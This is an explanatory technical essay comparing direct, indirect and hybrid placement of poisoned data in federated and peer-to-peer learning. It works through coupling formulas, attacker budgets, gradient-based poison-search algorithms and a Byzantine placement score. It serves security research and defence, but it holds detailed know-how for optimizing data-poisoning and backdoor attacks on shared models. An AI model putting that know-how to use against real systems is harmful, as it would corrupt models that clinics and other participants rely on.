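# Where an attacker places poisoned data in distributed learning: direct, indirect and hybrid placement compared

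## What poisoning is, and the three places an attacker can put the data

Distributed learning methods train machine-learning models on data that never leaves the people or organisations holding it. The participants, known as nodes or clients, may be phones, clinics or companies. Each node trains on its own records and shares only model parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or changes to them. The best-known version is federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind, because the photos people take and the text they type are valuable for training but too private to upload.

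Keeping data on each node has a security drawback, because nobody else can inspect it. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the records at a node, which can spoil that node's model and also models elsewhere, because the nodes learn from one another. An attacker who wants to damage the models of particular nodes can put the bad data in those nodes, in other nodes that influence them, or in some of each. How much this choice matters depends first on how the nodes share what they learn.

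### Three ways for nodes to learn together

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020) simulated six clinics, A to F, that each want a model to flag abnormal endoscopy images. They used 9,769 images of lesions and 9,768 healthy ones, dividing the lesion images among the clinics by disease and the healthy images at random, so the clinics were similar but not identical.

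The clinics could share one model through a central server. In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients in each round. Every selected client trains it further on local data and returns the result, and the server averages what comes back:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the model from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total. If all six clinics take part and clinic A holds a quarter of the images, its model gets a quarter of the weight in the average. Every clinic then receives the averaged model, and the next round begins.

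A single model can suit nobody very well when the clinics see different diseases. Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, let each node keep a model of its own and tied the models together with a matrix of relationships, $\Omega$. One common version of the training problem, the one Sun and colleagues later attacked, is

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_m,\,\Omega}\ \sum_{\ell}F_\ell(w_\ell)+\lambda_1\sum_{i,j}\Omega_{ij}\,w_i^\top w_j+\lambda_2\sum_{\ell}\|w_\ell\|^2$$

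Here $F_\ell(w_\ell)$ measures how badly the model $w_\ell$ of node $\ell$ fits that node's own examples, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term runs over all pairs of nodes and ties their models together. A negative entry of $\Omega$ for A and D lowers the total when their models point the same way, so training draws them together, while a zero entry leaves the pair without a direct tie. Training alternates between the nodes updating their models with $\Omega$ fixed and a central computer recalculating $\Omega$ from the fixed models, without access to any data. A poisoned model can therefore also shift the estimate of which nodes resemble each other.

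These two designs lie on a spectrum. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes it as running from one global model to a different model for every client, with groups of clients sharing a model in between.

The clinics could also do without a central computer and average with their neighbours. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each node trains locally, collects its neighbours' models, and replaces its own model with a weighted average of theirs and its own, $\theta_i^+=\sum_j w_{ij}\theta_j$. The table of weights $w_{ij}$ is called the mixing matrix. In this paper, two connected nodes with $d_i$ and $d_j$ neighbours give each other's models the weight $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, and each node gives its own model the remaining weight. If the six clinics form a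 ring, each clinic gives a weight of one third to its own model and to each of its two neighbours' models. A change at A reaches B and F after one round of averaging and D, on the far side, after three. A server that weights all clients equally is the special case in which every weight is one sixth and a change at any clinic reaches all the others in one round.

All three designs couple the nodes, which means that a change in one node's data changes another node's model, by an amount that depends partly on the averaging weights or $\Omega$. Without this coupling, an attacker could hurt a clinic only through that clinic's own records.

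### Bad data and false updates

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning broadly as an attack on a machine-learning algorithm during its training stage. It traces the first known case to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from the messages it received.

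*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning, which manipulates the data and so corrupts the model indirectly, from model poisoning, which interferes with the learning process itself. A data poisoner at clinic A might relabel lesions as healthy, alter the images while leaving the labels correct, or add images from an unrelated source. The clinic's software then trains on this data as usual and sends the result unaltered. A model poisoner controls the software and can make it send any numbers to the server or the neighbours. Researchers call a node controlled this way Byzantine.

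*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) treats model poisoning as the stronger attack, because the submitted update need not correspond to any real training. A short calculation that Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, set out makes the difference concrete. Suppose the server moves the global model $G$ by the average of the changes that $n$ clients propose, scaled by a rate $\eta$:

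$$G_{\text{new}}=G+\eta\cdot\frac{(L_1-G)+(L_2-G)+\dots+(L_n-G)}{n}$$

Late in training, the honest clients' models $L_i$ barely differ from $G$, so their terms in the average are close to zero. An attacker who multiplies its own change by $n/\eta$ cancels the server's scaling, and the new global model is then very nearly the attacker's model. With six clinics and $\eta=1$, that factor is six. A clinic that only trains on bad images cannot amplify the resulting change, which the server divides by six.

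Results about Byzantine nodes therefore need care when applied to the placement of poisoned data. A Byzantine node can send whatever poisoned data would have produced, so its best attack is at least as damaging as the best data poisoning at the same node. But a specific Byzantine attack from the literature may still be weaker than a well-designed set of poisoned samples.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want the model to perform worse overall, which NIST calls availability poisoning and many papers call an untargeted attack. Others want a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first such attack, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into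 that class. At the clinics, a small mark in the corner of an endoscopy picture might make the model report healthy tissue. Accuracy on images without the trigger can stay high, so researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test images with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker intended.

The word "targeted" causes some confusion here because most of the security literature uses it for attacks on particular *inputs*, as with a backdoor. A target *node* is a participant whose model the attacker wants to damage, so an attacker can aim an "untargeted" attack, one meant to do general damage, at three chosen clinics.

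### Direct, indirect and hybrid placement

Zhao, An and colleagues (2018) defined the three placements in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, for related learning tasks whose data are stored in one place. Sun and colleagues applied the definitions to federated nodes almost unchanged. They use two sets: the target nodes $\mathcal{N}_{\text{tar}}$, whose models the attacker wants to damage, and the source nodes $\mathcal{N}_{\text{sou}}$, into which the attacker puts corrupted data. Both papers describe the hybrid case only in words, but it is easy to express with sets. Suppose the targets are clinics A, B and C.

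| Placement | Condition | Possible source clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $\mathcal{N}_{\text{sou}}=\mathcal{N}_{\text{tar}}$ | A, B, C |
| Indirect | $\mathcal{N}_{\text{sou}}\cap\mathcal{N}_{\text{tar}}=\emptyset$ | D, E, F |
| Hybrid | $\mathcal{N}_{\text{sou}}$ contains both targets and non-targets | A, B, D |

Under direct placement, A, B and C each train on their own poisoned images, and the coupling also spreads some of the damage among them. Under indirect placement, their own records stay clean, and any harm reaches them from D, E and F through the learning protocol. In the hybrid example, A and B are harmed both by their own poisoned records and through the protocol, while C, whose records are clean, is harmed only through the protocol, as in an indirect attack.

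Zhao and colleagues had practical situations in mind. In a direct attack, someone who wants a shop's software to misjudge the reviews of certain products can write reviews of those products. An indirect attack suits someone who wants to distort another customer's recommendations. They usually cannot change that customer's history, but they can open fake accounts and submit data through them.

In both papers the attacker solves the same problem whatever the placement. In Sun and colleagues' notation, with $\hat{D}_s$ for the data injected at source node $s$, it is

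$$\max_{\{\hat{D}_s\,:\,s\in\mathcal{N}_{\text{sou}}\}}\ \sum_{t\in\mathcal{N}_{\text{tar}}}\mathcal{L}_t(D_t,w_t)$$

subject to the condition that the models $w_t$ are what training produces from the clean and injected data together. The attacker looks for the injected samples that leave the targets' models with the largest loss on the targets' own clean data $D_t$. Changing the placement changes only which nodes' injected data the attacker may adjust.

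The three definitions don't cover an attacker who wants to damage A, B and C but poisons only A and B, because direct placement requires every target to be a source. This situation is ordinary for an attacker short of access or money, and is best called partial direct placement.

The three categories also fit some systems better than others. When a server sends all six clinics the same model, bad data at D gives A the same averaged model that bad data at A would have, so the distinction between direct and indirect placement matters much less. In peer-to-peer studies, the distinction can disappear for a different reason. Gabrielli and Tolomei measure damage as the average distance between the *honest* nodes' models and the models a clean run would have produced. Because that average excludes compromised nodes, every placement they compare is indirect in the sense used here, and they ask which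 one does the most harm.

### Stronger for what budget?

If the attacker has no limit, poisoning all six clinics is at least as damaging as poisoning only A, B and C, because the attacker could always fill the other three with harmless samples. Hybrid placement can then never do worse, so we learn nothing about placement from the comparison. If the attacker can use only three source clinics, adding a non-target means dropping a target, and either placement could do more damage. We therefore have to fix the attacker's budget before asking which placement is stronger, and there are at least three reasonable ways to do that.

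One way to compare the placements is to use the same number of source nodes for each. Sun and colleagues did this and found direct placement much more effective than the other two. They injected each source node with poisoned data equal to 20% of its clean data, so poison made up one sixth of the node's training data. For the hybrid attack, they drew as many source nodes as there were targets, at random from the whole network. With six clinics, three of them targets, there are 20 possible draws. One is the same as the direct attack and one is the same as the indirect attack. On average, a draw contains 1.5 targets, compared with three in direct placement.

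It is easy to overlook how many sources each attack poisons. When Zhao and colleagues tested whether their attack algorithm converged, they used a robot-arm dataset with seven tasks. The direct attack poisoned the three target tasks and the indirect attack poisoned the other four, which gave the indirect attacker one more source. In each poisoned task, the amount of poisoned data was 20% of the clean data.

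Holding the number of poisoned *samples* equal gives a different comparison when nodes differ in size. Suppose A, B and C hold 1,000 images each and D, E and F hold 4,000 each. At 20% per clinic, the direct attacker injects 600 images into A, B and C, while the indirect attacker injects 2,400 into D, E and F. If both inject 600, the indirect attacker's share falls to 5% of each clinic's clean data. An indirect attack that looked competitive at equal percentages might therefore look weak at equal sample counts.

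*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) proposes a budget that tracks both quantities. The attacker controls $k$ of $m$ parties and can shift each controlled party's data only a limited distance from the honest data, roughly a share $p$ of it. The paper proves that, when the clean model already makes some errors, some attack can always raise its average error on a chosen example by an amount that grows at least in proportion to $p\cdot k/m$. Controlling three of six clinics at 20% gives $0.2\times 3/6=0.1$, and the guarantee is the same for all six at 10% or one at 60%. This is a useful way to state a budget, but it cannot be used to answer questions about placement, because the guarantee concerns one shared model and does not specify *which* clinics the attacker controls.

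Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues report earlier experiments in which adding poisoned samples raised attack success faster than adding attackers did. Success rose linearly with the number of poisoned samples, and spreading a fixed number of samples over more attackers could also raise it.

The remaining option is to hold the attacker's effort equal, which is probably closest to how a real attacker would think but is the hardest to measure. Some nodes are harder to compromise than others. Suppose the targets A, B and C are well-guarded hospitals that take three units of effort each to compromise, while the non-targets D, E and F accept images from outside contributors and take one unit each. Three units are then enough to compromise either one target or all three non-targets. Full direct placement takes nine units, and the easiest hybrid, one hospital and one open clinic, takes four. An attacker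 limited to three units has to compare poisoning A alone with poisoning D, E and F together, but an experiment with three source clinics on each side does not test that comparison.

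## Theory: how poison at one node changes another node's model

An indirect attack can work only if poisoned data at one node changes the model at another. The size of the change depends on how strongly the nodes are coupled, how much data each node holds, and how much weight training gives to each node's data. An example with two clinics shows all of these effects and is small enough to work through by hand.

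### Two clinics with one number each

This example is an illustration and doesn't describe a real system. Clinics 1 and 2 each train a model that consists of a single number, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Left alone, each clinic would choose the average of its own data, $a_1$ or $a_2$. Joint training instead minimises

$$(w_1-a_1)^2+(w_2-a_2)^2+c\,(w_1-w_2)^2$$

The first two terms keep each model close to its own clinic's data. The last term penalises disagreement between the models, and $c$ sets how heavily. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both zero, which gives two equations:

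$$(1+c)\,w_1-c\,w_2=a_1,\qquad (1+c)\,w_2-c\,w_1=a_2$$

Solving them for the first clinic's model gives

$$w_1=\frac{1+c}{1+2c}\,a_1+\frac{c}{1+2c}\,a_2$$

The two fractions add up to one, so the model at clinic 1 is a weighted average of both clinics' data. If clinic 1 is the target, a direct attacker shifts $a_1$ and an indirect attacker shifts $a_2$.

| Coupling $c$ | Movement of $w_1$ per unit shift in $a_1$ (direct) | Movement of $w_1$ per unit shift in $a_2$ (indirect) |
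|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

For equal shifts, direct placement moves the target's model further than indirect placement at every finite $c$. The difference shrinks as the coupling grows, because the two clinics' models become more alike. Coupling also gives the target some protection against direct poison. At $c=1$, the clean data at clinic 2 reduces the movement of the target's model by a third of the shift.

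Real systems have the same structure, with more nodes and parameters. Jung (2025), in *Federated Learning*, builds a family of methods from a local loss at each node plus a penalty on differences between linked nodes' models. With no penalty, every node trains alone. Beyond a critical penalty strength, the models become nearly identical across the network.

For linear models trained with squared error, Schnoor and Tiomoko (2026), in *A Large-Dimensional Analysis of Least-Squares Federated Learning via Generalized Total Variation Minimization*, write the solution for any number of nodes in one line:

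$$\hat w=H^{-1}b,\qquad H=B+2\alpha\,(L\otimes I)$$

Here $\hat w$ stacks all the nodes' models into one vector, and $b$ stacks a vector from each node that measures how its features relate to its labels. The matrix $B$ depends only on the features at each node, $L$ records which nodes are linked and how strongly, and $\alpha$ sets the overall coupling. The symbol $\otimes I$ means that the same links apply to every parameter. An attacker who changes labels at node $s$ changes only that node's part of $b$. The model at node $t$ then changes by the $(t,s)$ block of $H^{-1}$ times the change in $b$ at node $s$. For the two clinics, those blocks are the two fractions above.

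Keeping the coupling $\alpha$ low to limit indirect poisoning can make the models less accurate. Schnoor and Tiomoko show that when all nodes draw the same number of samples from the same distribution, accuracy in large problems is highest when $\alpha$ grows without limit, which amounts to pooling all the data. When the nodes differ, the best value balances the noise in each node's small dataset against the error from borrowing from neighbours with different data. The clinics that gain most from sharing will therefore often be the ones most exposed to indirect poison.

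### When the clinics hold different amounts of data

So far we have measured an attack by how far it shifts the averages, but the attacker's effort depends on how many samples it alters. Let the clinics hold $n_1$ and $n_2$ samples, and suppose the attacker changes existing samples by $\delta$ each, so the sample sizes stay the same. Altering one sample shifts the average at clinic $i$ by $\delta/n_i$. The effect on the models depends on how the training problem weights the clinics.

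Suppose every *clinic* counts equally, whatever its size. The training problem is then the one above, and one altered sample moves the target's model by

$$\frac{1+c}{1+2c}\cdot\frac{\delta}{n_1}\ \text{ (direct)},\qquad \frac{c}{1+2c}\cdot\frac{\delta}{n_2}\ \text{ (indirect)}$$

Indirect placement moves the target's model further per altered sample than direct placement does whenever $n_2/n_1<c/(1+c)$. Suppose $c=1$, with 100 samples at the target and 20 at the source. Altering one sample at the target moves its model by $0.0067\,\delta$, while altering one at the source moves the target's model by $0.0167\,\delta$, two and a half times as far. But the source has only 20 samples, and altering all of them moves the target's model by $0.33\,\delta$, the same as altering 50 at the target. An attacker who can alter more than 50 samples is therefore better off with direct than with purely indirect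 placement.

Now suppose every *sample* counts equally. The training problem becomes

$$n_1(w_1-a_1)^2+n_2(w_2-a_2)^2+c\,(w_1-w_2)^2$$

and one altered sample moves the target's model by

$$\frac{n_2+c}{D}\,\delta\ \text{ (direct)},\qquad \frac{c}{D}\,\delta\ \text{ (indirect)},\qquad D=n_1n_2+c\,(n_1+n_2)$$

Direct placement now has more effect per poisoned sample than indirect placement for any pair of sizes, by a factor of $1+n_2/c$. The coupling $c$ is on a different scale here because the formula compares it with whole sample counts. With the same two clinics and $c=20$, the factor is two. The factor approaches one as the source's sample count $n_2$ shrinks, but never falls below it.

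Both kinds of weighting occur in the literature. Smith and colleagues add up the loss over all samples, so larger nodes count for more. Zhao and colleagues divide each task's loss by its number of samples, as do Schnoor and Tiomoko. Sun and colleagues sum over samples in the learning problem but divide by the sample count in the attack. The difference probably mattered little in their experiments on Parkinson's disease, where each patient's dataset had between 101 and 168 samples. In the two-clinic model, even with the smallest of those sources and the largest of those targets, indirect placement would be stronger per sample only if $c$ were above 1.5. In a network of phones, where one user may have a hundred times as much data as another, the choice of weighting could decide which placement is stronger.

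The weighting also determines whether a target can protect itself by collecting more honest data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies systems in which an honest user with enough data recovers their preferred model almost exactly, whatever the other users supply. The two-clinic model has this property if every sample counts equally, since $w_1$ approaches $a_1$ as $n_1$ grows. It lacks the property if every clinic counts equally, because the target's own data then has a fixed share of $(1+c)/(1+2c)$, however much of it there is, and the source's data determines the rest. Even when the property holds, Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the amount of data a user needs depends on what the others submit, so an attacker can raise it by submitting more.

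### Finding the poison: a problem inside a problem

The two-clinic model shows how much a given shift at one clinic affects the other clinic's model, but the attacker still has to find data that produces a harmful shift. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual formulation of this problem as a two-level optimisation. On the inner level, the victim trains a model on data that includes the poison. On the outer level, the attacker uses that model to improve the poison, and then the victim's training has to run again.

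For federated multi-task learning, the outer level is the maximisation that all three placements share: the attacker chooses the sources' injected data to raise the targets' loss on their clean data. The models that enter this loss come from the inner level, where training chooses the models $W$ and the relationship matrix $\Omega$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{\mathcal L_\ell(\tilde D_\ell,\,w_\ell)}{|\tilde D_\ell|}+\mathcal R(W,\Omega)$$

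The columns of $W$ are the nodes' models. The set $\tilde D_\ell$ contains all of node $\ell$'s training data, clean and injected, and $|\tilde D_\ell|$ is the number of samples in it. Only the sources have injected samples. The last term, $\mathcal R$, couples the models. Sun and colleagues use $\lambda_1\operatorname{tr}(W\Omega W^\top)+\lambda_2\|W\|^2$, a compact form of the penalties on pairs of nodes and on large weights in their learning problem.

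No formula gives the trained models directly as a function of the poison, so both algorithms, Zhao and colleagues' PATOM and Sun and colleagues' AT²FL, improve the attack in small steps. Each starts with random injected samples and trains the victim's models on the clean and injected data together. It then calculates how a small change in each injected sample's features would alter the targets' loss, moves the features in the direction that raises the loss, and updates the models. The injected samples' labels never change. If a step makes a sample's features too large, the algorithm scales them back. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, this limit kept the poison on the same scale as the clean data.

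The hard part is working out how a sample at source $s$ affects the loss at target $t$. The chain rule splits the effect in two:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_t}{\partial \hat x_s}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L_t}{\partial w_t}\cdot\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial \hat x_s}$$

The first factor is easy, because it needs only the target's model and data. For the second, both papers use the fact that at the end of training no small change to the models can lower the training objective any further. In PATOM, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives each model as a weighted sum of *all* the samples in the system:

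$$w_t=\sum_i \Phi_{it}\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_{ij},\qquad \Phi=\Omega\,(\lambda_1\Omega+\lambda_2 I)^{-1}$$

The inner sum runs over the clean and injected samples at node $i$. Each sample has a dual variable, $\alpha_{ij}$, which measures how strongly it influences the models. With squared error, $\alpha_{ij}$ equals twice the gap between the sample's label and the model's prediction, divided by the number of samples at the node. A sample therefore has no influence if the model already fits it, and its influence grows as the fit gets worse or the node gets smaller. The example of the two clinics showed the same effect of node size.

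If the dual variables stay constant, a change in an injected sample $\hat x_s$ moves $w_t$ by $\hat\alpha_s\Phi_{st}$ times that change. For squared error, the effect on the loss at one of the target's samples $(x_t,y_t)$ is then

$$2\,(w_t^\top x_t-y_t)\;x_t\;\hat\alpha_s\;\Phi_{st}$$

The entry $\Phi_{st}$ is the coupling factor. Under direct placement it is the target's own diagonal entry, $\Phi_{tt}$, and under indirect placement it links the source to the target. If it is zero, the gradient is also zero, and the algorithm cannot improve the injected sample.

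Zhao and colleagues set $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.1$ in their convergence experiments. With those settings, for two tasks with equal variances and a learned correlation of 0.8, the formula gives an indirect factor of 1.91 and a direct factor of 2.82, so the indirect factor is 68% of the direct one. A correlation of $-0.8$ gives an indirect factor of $-1.91$, which is just as useful to the attacker, who only has to push the source in the opposite direction. If the correlation is zero, the indirect factor is also zero.

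The gradient also contains $x_t$ and $y_t$, the target's own samples. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker fully knows the victim's model. But in a federated system, an indirect attacker has by definition placed no poison in the target, and may never have seen its records. The attacker would have to guess the target's data or find a substitute, which would probably make the attack weaker than the formula suggests.

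### What the algorithms leave out

PATOM and AT²FL hold $\Omega$ constant when computing the gradient, even though the poison changes $\Omega$. They recalculate $\Omega$ when they update the models, but each gradient step still leaves out the poison's effect on $\Omega$.

Freezing the dual variables is a cruder shortcut because it ignores how the target's clean samples respond to poison. As poison moves the target's model, those samples fit worse and pull the model back. If we add a small penalty of $0.01(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the two-clinic problem and set $c=0.25$, the indirect factor is 96% of the direct one with frozen dual variables, but 20% in the full solution. A large coupling factor therefore shows that a route from source to target exists, but it can badly overstate the damage when the target has good data of its own.

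The frozen calculation can even get the direction of the effect wrong. For a single node with one feature and squared error, the true effect of increasing an injected feature $\hat x$ has the sign of $\hat y-2\hat x w$, where $\hat y$ is the sample's label. The frozen calculation gives the sign of $\hat y-\hat x w$. The two signs differ when the model's prediction is between half the label and the full label. Attackers usually want samples whose labels are far from the model's prediction, and those samples don't have this problem.

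*Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact calculation of how one sample affects every task's model, without freezing anything. It covers models that share some parameters or that a penalty pulls towards a common vector. A sample affects other tasks only through the shared parameters, but it also affects its own task directly. Tu, Liu and colleagues checked the predictions by removing single samples and retraining, on ten synthetic tasks and on movement data from 30 people carrying phones. The predicted and actual changes in loss lay close to a straight line, both within a task and between tasks.

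The effect of removing a whole task was harder to predict. On the synthetic data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the target task. A poisoner who adds 20% to a node's data makes a change somewhere between these two cases. I would trust linear theory more for identifying which nodes matter to a target than for estimating how much damage a large attack does.

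Finally, the search may stop short of the best attack. Both algorithms find a local optimum, meaning a set of poisoned samples that no small change would improve. Zhao and colleagues tried several starting points and reached very similar values, but a better attack could still exist elsewhere. The algorithms also maximize the loss on the targets' training data, and a higher training loss doesn't always mean more errors on new data. The damage they achieve is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access could do.

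### Two meanings of the relationship matrix

Both papers use $\Omega$ for the matrix that links the nodes, but with different meanings. For Zhao and colleagues it is a covariance matrix, in which a positive entry marks two similar tasks and a zero marks unrelated ones, and their penalty contains its inverse, $\Omega^{-1}$. The penalty that Sun and colleagues print contains $\Omega$ itself, so a *negative* entry draws two models together. The two-clinic example uses Sun and colleagues' form, with $\lambda_1=c$ and an entry of $-1$ between the clinics.

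This matters for the coupling factor. AT²FL multiplies the gradient by $\Omega(t,s)$ instead of $\Phi_{st}$. For the penalty that Sun and colleagues print, the derivation used in PATOM would give an entry of $(\lambda_1\Omega+\lambda_2 I)^{-1}$, up to a constant. Smith and colleagues also use this inverse matrix when they split the training across nodes. For two clinics, the entry in $\Omega$ is $-1$, but the corresponding entry in the inverse is positive, so raising $a_2$ raises $w_1$.

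The most likely explanation is that Sun and colleagues were thinking of a covariance matrix, since they discuss $\Omega$ as a table of correlations and attribute the success of indirect attacks to its high entries. In that case, $\Omega(t,s)$ is a fair approximation to PATOM's factor, up to a constant, when the $\lambda_2$ term dominates. But their formula also replaces the dual variable with its most recent change, which should shrink as training converges. If their code follows the printed formulas, a poor search for the poison could explain part of the weakness they measured in indirect attacks.

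The difference also affects how a defender should interpret a zero in $\Omega$. Smith and colleagues describe a version in which $\Omega$ is a precision matrix, the inverse of a covariance matrix. A zero then means that two models are independent *once the other models are known*, so one can still influence the other through a third node. Take three clinics in a row, with $c=1$ between neighbours and no link between the ends. A unit shift in the data at one end moves the model at the other end by $1/8$. The same shift would move that model by $1/4$ if it were in the middle clinic's data, and by $5/8$ if it were in the model's own data. A defender checking which nodes could harm a target should therefore use the full inverse, $H^{-1}$ in the linear case, because it accounts for indirect paths and for how much clean data limits the shift.

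### Why a hybrid attack lands in between, and what could change that

Suppose an attacker can alter a fixed number of samples in the two clinics and puts a share $h$ of them into the target. If one altered sample moves the target's model by $g_d$ at the target and by $g_i$ at the source, the average movement per sample is

$$h\,g_d+(1-h)\,g_i$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, and the attacker does best by putting all the poison where the yield is higher. With 100 samples at each clinic, $c=1$ and ten samples to alter by 10 units each, direct placement moves the target's model by 0.67, indirect placement by 0.33, and an even split by 0.50.

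The same thing happens with several targets. In the six-clinic example, let the targets be A, B and C, and let each clinic have a one-number model that a penalty of strength 2 pulls towards the average of all six. The attacker shifts the data at three clinics by one unit each. Poisoning A, B and C moves the targets' models by 0.67 on average, and poisoning D, E and F moves them by 0.33. The hybrid choice of A, B and D gives 0.56, because A and B move by 0.67 and C by 0.33. Each target among the three poisoned clinics adds 0.11 to the average movement. Sun and colleagues drew their hybrid sources at random, with half of all nodes as targets, so this example predicts hybrid damage midway between direct and indirect on average. The hybrid damage they measured fell between the two on all five datasets.

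This argument holds only if the effect of poison grows in proportion to its amount, which isn't true of injected samples. Unlike altered samples, they enlarge the dataset, so each one has less effect than the one before. If $k$ injected samples all lie a distance $\delta$ from the clean average of $n$ samples, they shift the average by $\delta k/(n+k)$. Suppose both clinics hold 100 clean samples and count equally, $c=1$, and the attacker can inject 100 samples. Putting all of them into the target moves its model by $0.333\,\delta$. Putting 76 into the target and 24 into the source moves it by $0.352\,\delta$, so the hybrid beats both pure placements. The gain is small, and at $c=1$ a split only helps once the budget exceeds 41% of one clinic's clean data. For a split to help an attacker limited to 20%, $c$ would have to be above about 2.3.

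A relationship matrix learned from the models could give a hybrid attack a larger advantage. In one version described by Smith and colleagues, training recalculates the matrix, $\Omega$, from the inner products of the nodes' weight vectors. If indirect poison turns the source's model at right angles to the target's, it removes the link through which the poison acts. A hybrid attacker can poison both nodes so that their models stay aligned. Zhao and colleagues found that poison can change these links drastically. In a hybrid attack on their robot-arm data, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the learned correlation between two tasks went from $-0.99$ to $0.99$. The poisoned tasks also tended to become strongly correlated. They did not test how much of the damage came from these changes, so it is still unknown whether a hybrid attacker can exploit them.

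The spread of poison also depends on the form of the penalty. With a squared penalty, the pull between two models grows with the distance between them, so an extreme source can move its neighbours' models arbitrarily far. Farhadkhani and colleagues study users whose models are tied to a common one, and prove that with convex losses, a user with enough fabricated data can bring the common model arbitrarily close to any point that false gradients could steadily steer it to. They recommend penalising the plain distance instead, which caps each user's pull. If the two clinics used $c\,|w_1-w_2|$ and started with equal averages, no amount of poison at clinic 2 could move the target's model by more than $c/2$. Once a source reaches its cap, the attacker has to corrupt another node to do more damage.

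## Theory: how poison spreads through a peer-to-peer network

In the two-clinic example, a penalty inside a single training problem tied the models together. Peer-to-peer nodes have no shared training problem and instead average their models with their neighbours' each round, so the damage at a target depends on how far the poison has spread by the time training stops.

### Averaging with a mixing matrix

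Take five clinics in a line, numbered 1 to 5, each linked only to the clinics next to it. They use the averaging rule of Gabrielli and Tolomei, with the weight $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$ on a link between clinics with $d_i$ and $d_j$ neighbours. Every link in this line touches at least one clinic with two neighbours, so every link has weight $1/3$. That leaves a clinic's own model with $2/3$ at the ends and $1/3$ elsewhere:

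$$W=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Row $i$ lists the weights that clinic $i$ gives to the five models, and column $k$ lists the weights that clinic $k$'s model receives. The rows sum to one because each new model is an average. Linked clinics give each other the same weight, so the matrix is symmetric and its columns also sum to one. Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026) call these Metropolis weights in *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, and point out that averaging leaves the sum of all the models unchanged when the columns sum to one.

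Averaging for $t$ rounds multiplies the models by $W^t$. The entry of $W^t$ in row $i$ and column $k$ is the weight of clinic $k$'s starting model in clinic $i$'s model after those rounds. After two rounds, for example, clinic 3's starting model has a weight of $1/3\times1/3=1/9$ in clinic 1's model, because the only route between the two clinics runs through clinic 2.

### Byzantine Placement Influence

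Now let an attacker control a set of nodes $\mathcal B$. In every round, each of them adds a push of strength $\alpha$, always in the same direction, to the model it sends. The drift $\Delta$ is each node's departure from its clean-run model. If $\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B}$ is a column with a 1 for each of the attacker's nodes and a 0 for every other node, the drift along the push direction follows

$$\Delta^{(t+1)}=W\Delta^{(t)}+\alpha W\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B}$$

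The first term spreads the drift that has already built up, and the second adds the new pushes. Starting from zero, the drift is $\alpha W\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B}$ after one round and $\alpha(W+W^2)\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B}$ after two. After $T$ rounds it is

$$\Delta^{(T)}=\alpha\,S\,\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B},\qquad S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}W^t$$

The last push has gone through one round of averaging and the first has gone through $T$. The entry $S_{ik}$ is the exposure of node $i$ to node $k$, in units of one push. Byzantine Placement Influence, or BPI, is the total exposure of the honest nodes $\mathcal H$ to the attacker's nodes, divided by the number of honest nodes:

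$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\sum_{k\in\mathcal B}S_{ik}$$

An attacker can calculate this score for any candidate set without training a model, but the calculation assumes that the links never change and that the attacker knows all of them. It also assumes that the honest nodes use plain averaging, because a rule that rejects suspicious models would make the weights depend on the models themselves. Gabrielli and Tolomei justify assuming full knowledge of the network by the usual security principle that a system shouldn't rely on secrecy, which is reasonable for a defender who wants to know the worst case.

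The assumption of a constant push is harder to accept for poisoned data. Any attack can be split into a clean update plus a disturbance, as Gabrielli and Tolomei argue, but the disturbance from a clinic with relabelled images can change in size from round to round and point in a different direction from another clinic's. If clinics 2 and 4 pushed equally hard in opposite directions, their effects on clinic 3 would cancel, but BPI would add them. The formula also ignores how the honest clinics' own training responds to the drift.

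### Every node emits the same total

For the line of five clinics and three rounds, the exposures are

$$S\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.70&1.00&0.26&0.04&0\\1.00&0.96&0.78&0.22&0.04\\0.26&0.78&0.93&0.78&0.26\\0.04&0.22&0.78&0.96&1.00\\0&0.04&0.26&1.00&1.70\end{pmatrix}$$

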